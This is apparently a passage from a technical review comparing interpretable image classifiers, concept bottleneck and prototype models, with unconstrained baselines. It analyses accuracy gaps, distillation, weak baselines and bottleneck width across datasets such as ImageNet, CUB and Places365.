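The choice of vision-language model affects the gap more than the choice of backbone does. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more, which is true of accuracy but not of the gap. On ResNet-50, the gap ranges from 1.2 points with SigLIP to 5.7 with SAIL. With any one of the four vision-language models, the gap varies less than that across backbones. SAIL has the largest gap on every backbone, even though it was best at separating relevant concepts from Roman law terms in the team's entropy test. So a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the scores closely follow the concepts' names.

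### Training the bottleneck to imitate the probe

These CBMs learned partly from the probe, through a technique called *distillation*. The probe trains first. It scores every class for each training picture, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The CBM's last layer then learns from both the true label and these probabilities, which add information about the wrong classes by showing which ones the probe gives higher probabilities.

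To raise those smaller probabilities, the method divides the scores by a *temperature* before applying softmax. If three classes score 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. With a temperature of 2, the value used for both datasets below, they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

Tapli and colleagues measured the gain on ResNet-50 with SAIL's concept scores, over ten runs.

| Dataset | Linear probe | CBM without distillation | CBM with distillation | Remaining gap | Excess error |
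|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30 | 82.27 | 85.47 | 5.83 | 67% |
| Places365 | 47.33 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 11.89 | 23% |

Distillation closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth of it on Places365. On Places365, the distilled CBM makes 119 extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures, twice as many as on ImageNet100. Its excess error relative to the probe's is only a third as high, because the probe itself gets more than half of the scenes wrong. The ImageNet100 results alone understate how many correct predictions this bottleneck can lose.

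Distillation works better on a CBM without the non-linear layer, raising its accuracy on ImageNet100 from 87.96% to 90.37%, within one percentage point of the probe's accuracy. This is unsurprising because a linear CBM with enough concepts can reproduce the probe exactly (the linearity problem).

Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled models still need testing for concept leakage. In their design, the concept predictor finishes training before distillation begins, so distillation can't add information to the scores, but it can train the last layer to use information the scores already leak.

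### A 2026 model beside a 2023 model

Tapli and colleagues also compare their best CBMs with the published accuracies of Label-free CBM and LaBo. On Places365 they report 54.6%, against 43.7% for Label-free CBM. But their model uses Perception Encoder and the older one uses ResNet-50, so the 11-point lead is not evidence that the newer bottleneck loses less accuracy. On ResNet-50, their distilled CBM reached 35.4%, eight points below Label-free CBM. That deficit probably comes partly from SAIL's concept scores and partly from the non-linear layer, which makes the new bottleneck harder to bypass.

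On CIFAR-100 the lead is larger, at 92.5% against Label-free CBM's 65.1%. Label-free CBM used a CLIP ResNet-50 for this dataset, and a linear probe on that backbone reaches 70.1%, so even a bottleneck that lost no accuracy would have finished about 22 points behind.

Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% on the CUB bird dataset, but they name ResNet-18 as the backbone in their main text and Perception Encoder in the supplement. Perception Encoder seems more likely, because the ResNet-18 that Oikarinen and colleagues used scored 76.7% without a bottleneck. On the full ImageNet, the new model scores 81.6%, below the 84.0% that LaBo reached three years earlier with 50,000 concepts and an older but large CLIP backbone.

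Comparing accuracy across different backbones can be misleading. In the ImageNet100 grid, the CBM that uses SAIL scores and a Perception Encoder backbone is 2.3 points more accurate than the unconstrained probe on ResNet-50, but it makes 87% more mistakes than the unconstrained probe on Perception Encoder.

### Prototypes on ImageNet

Most early prototype networks classified only birds, cars and dogs, and *ProtoQuant* describes poor accuracy on ImageNet as a common weakness of prototype networks. Its method starts from a frozen classifier and has two stages. The first uses no labels and learns a *codebook*, a list of prototypes that together approximate the backbone's patch features. The second takes each prototype's best match in the image and learns non-negative weights from prototypes to classes.

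*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no class labels until the final probe. Its model has a dictionary of 1,024 unnamed part concepts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose. For each picture, it selects at most 16 concepts and assigns every location to exactly one of those. It also gives each selected concept an *attribute*, a code for how, for example, this wheel differs from a typical wheel. A frozen DINOv2 backbone supplies the features and a summary vector for the whole picture. A small transformer learns to reconstruct the summary vector from only the concepts, their locations and their attributes, and a linear probe then classifies the reconstruction.

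The table compares both models with unconstrained classifiers that use the same backbones, on the full ImageNet. InfoDisent is another prototype design for frozen backbones, and its results here are the ones listed in *ProtoQuant*.

| Model | Backbone | Unconstrained | Interpretable | Gap | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 13.1 | 68% |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 77.9 | 3.0 | 16% |
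| InfoDisent | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.8 | 1.3 | 8% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1 | 82.9 | 1.3 | 8% |
| InfoDisent | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 1.5 | 8% |
| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 0.6 | 3% |
| DisParQ | DINOv2-B/14 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.2 | 1% |

Here both measures fall on the newer backbones, which is much better evidence of progress than a falling gap alone. The ViT-B/16 baseline is slightly weak because it averages the patch features. The usual version classifies from the summary vector and scores 81.1%, which would raise ProtoQuant's gap to 0.9 points.

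DisParQ also comes within 0.1 points of its backbone on Places365 (55.3% against 55.4%). It loses more on finer categories, trailing the probe by 0.8 points on Stanford Dogs, 1.0 on CUB and 2.2 on Stanford Cars, where it makes 32% more mistakes. The result doesn't depend on DINOv2. Pardyl and colleagues tried seven configurations of six backbones, and DisParQ stayed within two points of the probe in six configurations and within 3.5 in the seventh.

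DisParQ's explanations are less direct than ProtoPNet's. The final weights apply to a reconstructed summary vector, whose numbers people can't interpret, and the transformer that produces it is a black box. DisParQ explains a prediction by deleting one concept at a time, reconstructing the vector and measuring how far the predicted class's score falls. In a user study, 120 participants matched a DisParQ concept to the right region of a new picture 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 25% for guessing. This suggests the concepts are fairly recognisable, but the study didn't test whether people can follow the step from concepts to class.

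### Weak baselines

Some recent papers report negative gaps. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) adapts frozen DINOv2 features with a small neural network and averages each resulting feature over the picture. An optimisation step then selects 50 features and assigns five to each class, whose score is the sum of those five. The features have no names, but a heat map shows where each one responds, and 95% of the evidence for the predicted species falls on or next to the bird.

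They report 88.3% on CUB, against 87.9% for a linear probe, and 94.0% on Stanford Cars, against 91.7%. They note that their probe scores lower than the one DINOv2's developers published, which could use up to four layers of the backbone and averaged patch features. Pardyl and colleagues' probe on the same backbone also scores higher than theirs.

*OPAL* has a similar problem, because the ordinary networks it is compared with score far below those listed in *ProtoQuant* for the same architectures. The method, which so far works only with convolutional backbones, gives each class five prototypes in fixed, mutually perpendicular directions and trains everything in one stage with an ordinary loss. It matches or beats the ordinary network in 39 of 45 tests and scores 2.9 points higher on average over all 45.

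| Model and backbone | Dataset | Accuracy | Own baseline | Gap | Stronger baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-QPM, DINOv2-B/14 | CUB | 88.3 | 87.9 | −0.4 | 90.4 | 2.1 |
| DINO-QPM, DINOv2-B/14 | Cars | 94.0 | 91.7 | −2.3 | 93.2 | −0.8 |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 85.6 | 84.2 | −1.4 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Cars | 90.3 | 87.8 | −2.5 | 92.4 | 2.1 |
| OPAL, ResNet-50 | CUB | 80.8 | 72.6 | −8.2 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
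| OPAL, ResNet-50 | Cars | 84.3 | 71.9 | −12.4 | 89.0 | 4.7 |

In five of the six rows, OPAL beats its original baseline but trails the stronger one. The new gaps are rough because they compare models trained with different teams' recipes, and OPAL might also gain from a better recipe. But OPAL's original baselines probably understate what an ordinary network can do. On Stanford Cars, the ordinary ConvNeXt's accuracy falls as the model grows, from 87.8% for Tiny to 83.9% for Small and 82.1% for Base, while OPAL's rises from 90.3% to 91.4%. OPAL's lead therefore grows from 2.5 to 9.3 points, mostly because the baseline gets worse.

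Another possible explanation for DINO-QPM's remaining lead on cars is its adapter, a four-layer network. The probe is a single linear layer, so the two differ in more than readability. With an ordinary dense last layer, the same adapter scores 92.9% on cars but only 78.1% on birds. That version isn't a fair baseline either, because it trained without the penalties that push the sparse model's features to concentrate on small regions, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that such a penalty raises accuracy a lot.

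With transformer backbones, the results also differ between birds and cars. *ProtoQuant* lists ProtoViT, a 2024 design, at 85.4% on CUB birds and 91.8% on Stanford Cars. An ordinary DeiT-Small scores 86.9% and 89.9%, so ProtoViT trails by 1.5 points on birds and leads by 1.9 on cars. Baniecki and Biecek, who attacked ProtoViT with car prototypes, got 86.1% on birds in their own runs, which would reduce the gap to 0.8 points. ProtoQuant on the same backbone matches the ordinary network on birds and beats it by 1.1 points on cars.

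### More data for learning prototypes

Larger datasets could also help prototype models by letting them learn prototypes before anyone has chosen the labels. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProtoSSL* on heart recordings (electrocardiograms) and sounds. Their model learns a bank of prototypes from unlabelled recordings. For a new task, an algorithm assigns each label the prototypes that respond most selectively to it, then replaces each prototype with the features of a real training example.

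On all six heart datasets, the fine-tuned version beat a prototype network trained from scratch on the task. On two of them, 4,000 labelled examples were enough to match what prototypes pretrained with labels achieved from more than 64,000. The gain was less consistent for sound. Pretraining without labels on AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips, raised accuracy on the city noises of UrbanSound8K from 75.6% to 82.0%, but pretraining with AudioSet's labels raised it to 84.0%. For recognising emotion in speech, training from scratch was best.

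Song and colleagues mainly compare prototype models with one another, to learn how well prototypes transfer. Ordinary networks also benefit from pretraining, so the prototype models' gains from it don't show that the gap has narrowed. Pretraining may matter more for the quality of the explanations. Seven final-year medical students judged 91% of the prototypes learned without labels to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66% of those learned directly on the task. However, the model with the higher-rated prototypes was slightly less accurate.

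### Why a gap shrinks

An accuracy gap can shrink because the benchmark is nearly solved, because the bottleneck passes more information, or because the backbone's features suit the readable model better. Only the last reason means that the same degree of readability now requires giving up less accuracy.

The gap equals the probe's error rate times the relative excess error, so it shrinks as a benchmark is nearly solved, even if the relative excess error stays the same. If the CBM with CLIP scores had kept its ResNet-50 excess error of 24.6% on Perception Encoder, the gap would have been 0.246 × 3.44 = 0.85 points. The actual gap is 0.72, so 1.29 points of the 1.42-point fall come from the probe making fewer mistakes. On DINOv2, the same calculation gives 1.79 points and the actual gap is 0.50, so most of the fall there comes from a lower relative excess error. For SAIL on Perception Encoder,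 the calculation gives 2.27 points but the actual gap is 3.00, so the relative excess error rose.

Oxford Flowers, with 102 kinds of flower, is an extreme case because DisParQ and its backbone both reach 99.7%, or about 18 mistakes each in 6,149 test pictures. At that level, almost any sensible method appears to lose no accuracy. Accuracy can also level off well below 100%. On Places365, the probes on CLIP and DINOv2, DisParQ, and Tapli and colleagues' best CBM all score between 54.6% and 55.4%. Many scenes may fit more than one label, in which case better features would stop helping and the gap would close for that reason alone.

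The width of the bottleneck is harder to compare, because the models restrict different things. DisParQ allows up to 16 concepts per picture, each with an attribute made of 16 codes. Each code has 64 possible values, so an attribute holds 96 bits and 16 attributes hold 1,536. The choice of concepts adds about 116 bits, and the map that assigns 1,024 locations to the 16 concepts adds up to 4,096, for a total of roughly 5,700. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the attributes, the probe's accuracy fell by 12.2 points. Much of the information that keeps the gap small is therefore in the attributes, which encode appearance and are harder to put into words than a concept such as "wheel".

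*ProtoQuant* measured the effect of width more directly, on CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny. When every class can use the whole codebook, its model reaches 87.8%, against 88.4% for the ordinary network. Keeping only the ten strongest prototypes per class cuts accuracy to 67.2%. Fine-tuning afterward raises it to 86.1%, so a version that a person could read trails the ordinary network by 2.3 points instead of 0.6. The total size of the codebook hardly matters beyond a few thousand prototypes, with accuracy at 87.7% for 4,000 and 87.4% for 128,000.

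Width may also explain part of ProtoQuant's improvement on ImageNet. The method's rule of thumb is ten prototypes per class, or about 10,000 for ImageNet. That is five times the number of features in ResNet-50 and 13 times the number in ViT-B/16, the backbone with the smallest gap.

DINO-QPM shows that a model with few features per class can still be accurate. Its 50 features allow 2,118,760 different sets of five, far more than are needed to distinguish 200 species. A version with 40 features and four per class is just as accurate. Training can select features that suit the classes, whereas a CBM with human-labelled concepts is limited to the attributes on its list.

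InfoDisent provides the best evidence that better features narrow the gap. Its gap on ImageNet falls from 13.1 points with ResNet-50 to 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large. The ordinary ConvNeXt-Large still gets 16% of the pictures wrong, so a nearly solved benchmark can't explain the drop. But strong features don't close the gap for every bottleneck. Pardyl and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites features as a combination of a few learned directions, on the same DINOv2 features as DisParQ and with the same limit of 16 concepts. It scored 36.9% on CUB, compared with 89.4% for DisParQ and 90.4% for the unconstrained probe. Part of that loss comes from averaging over patches, since the autoencoder's probe doesn't get a reconstruction of the summary vector. ProtoQuant trailed by only 0.8 points on birds with ConvNeXt-Tiny, but by 5.5 in Pardyl and colleagues' tests with DINOv2.

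A larger backbone can make an interpretable model less accurate. DINO-QPM scores 83.4% on CUB with the small version of DINOv2, 88.3% with the base version and 86.5% with the large one. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the large version's patch features contain little information about the whole picture. The average patch vector has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the summary vector in the base version but only 0.02 in the large one. An ordinary classifier can avoid this problem by using the summary vector, but a model that has to point to regions of the picture depends on the patch features.
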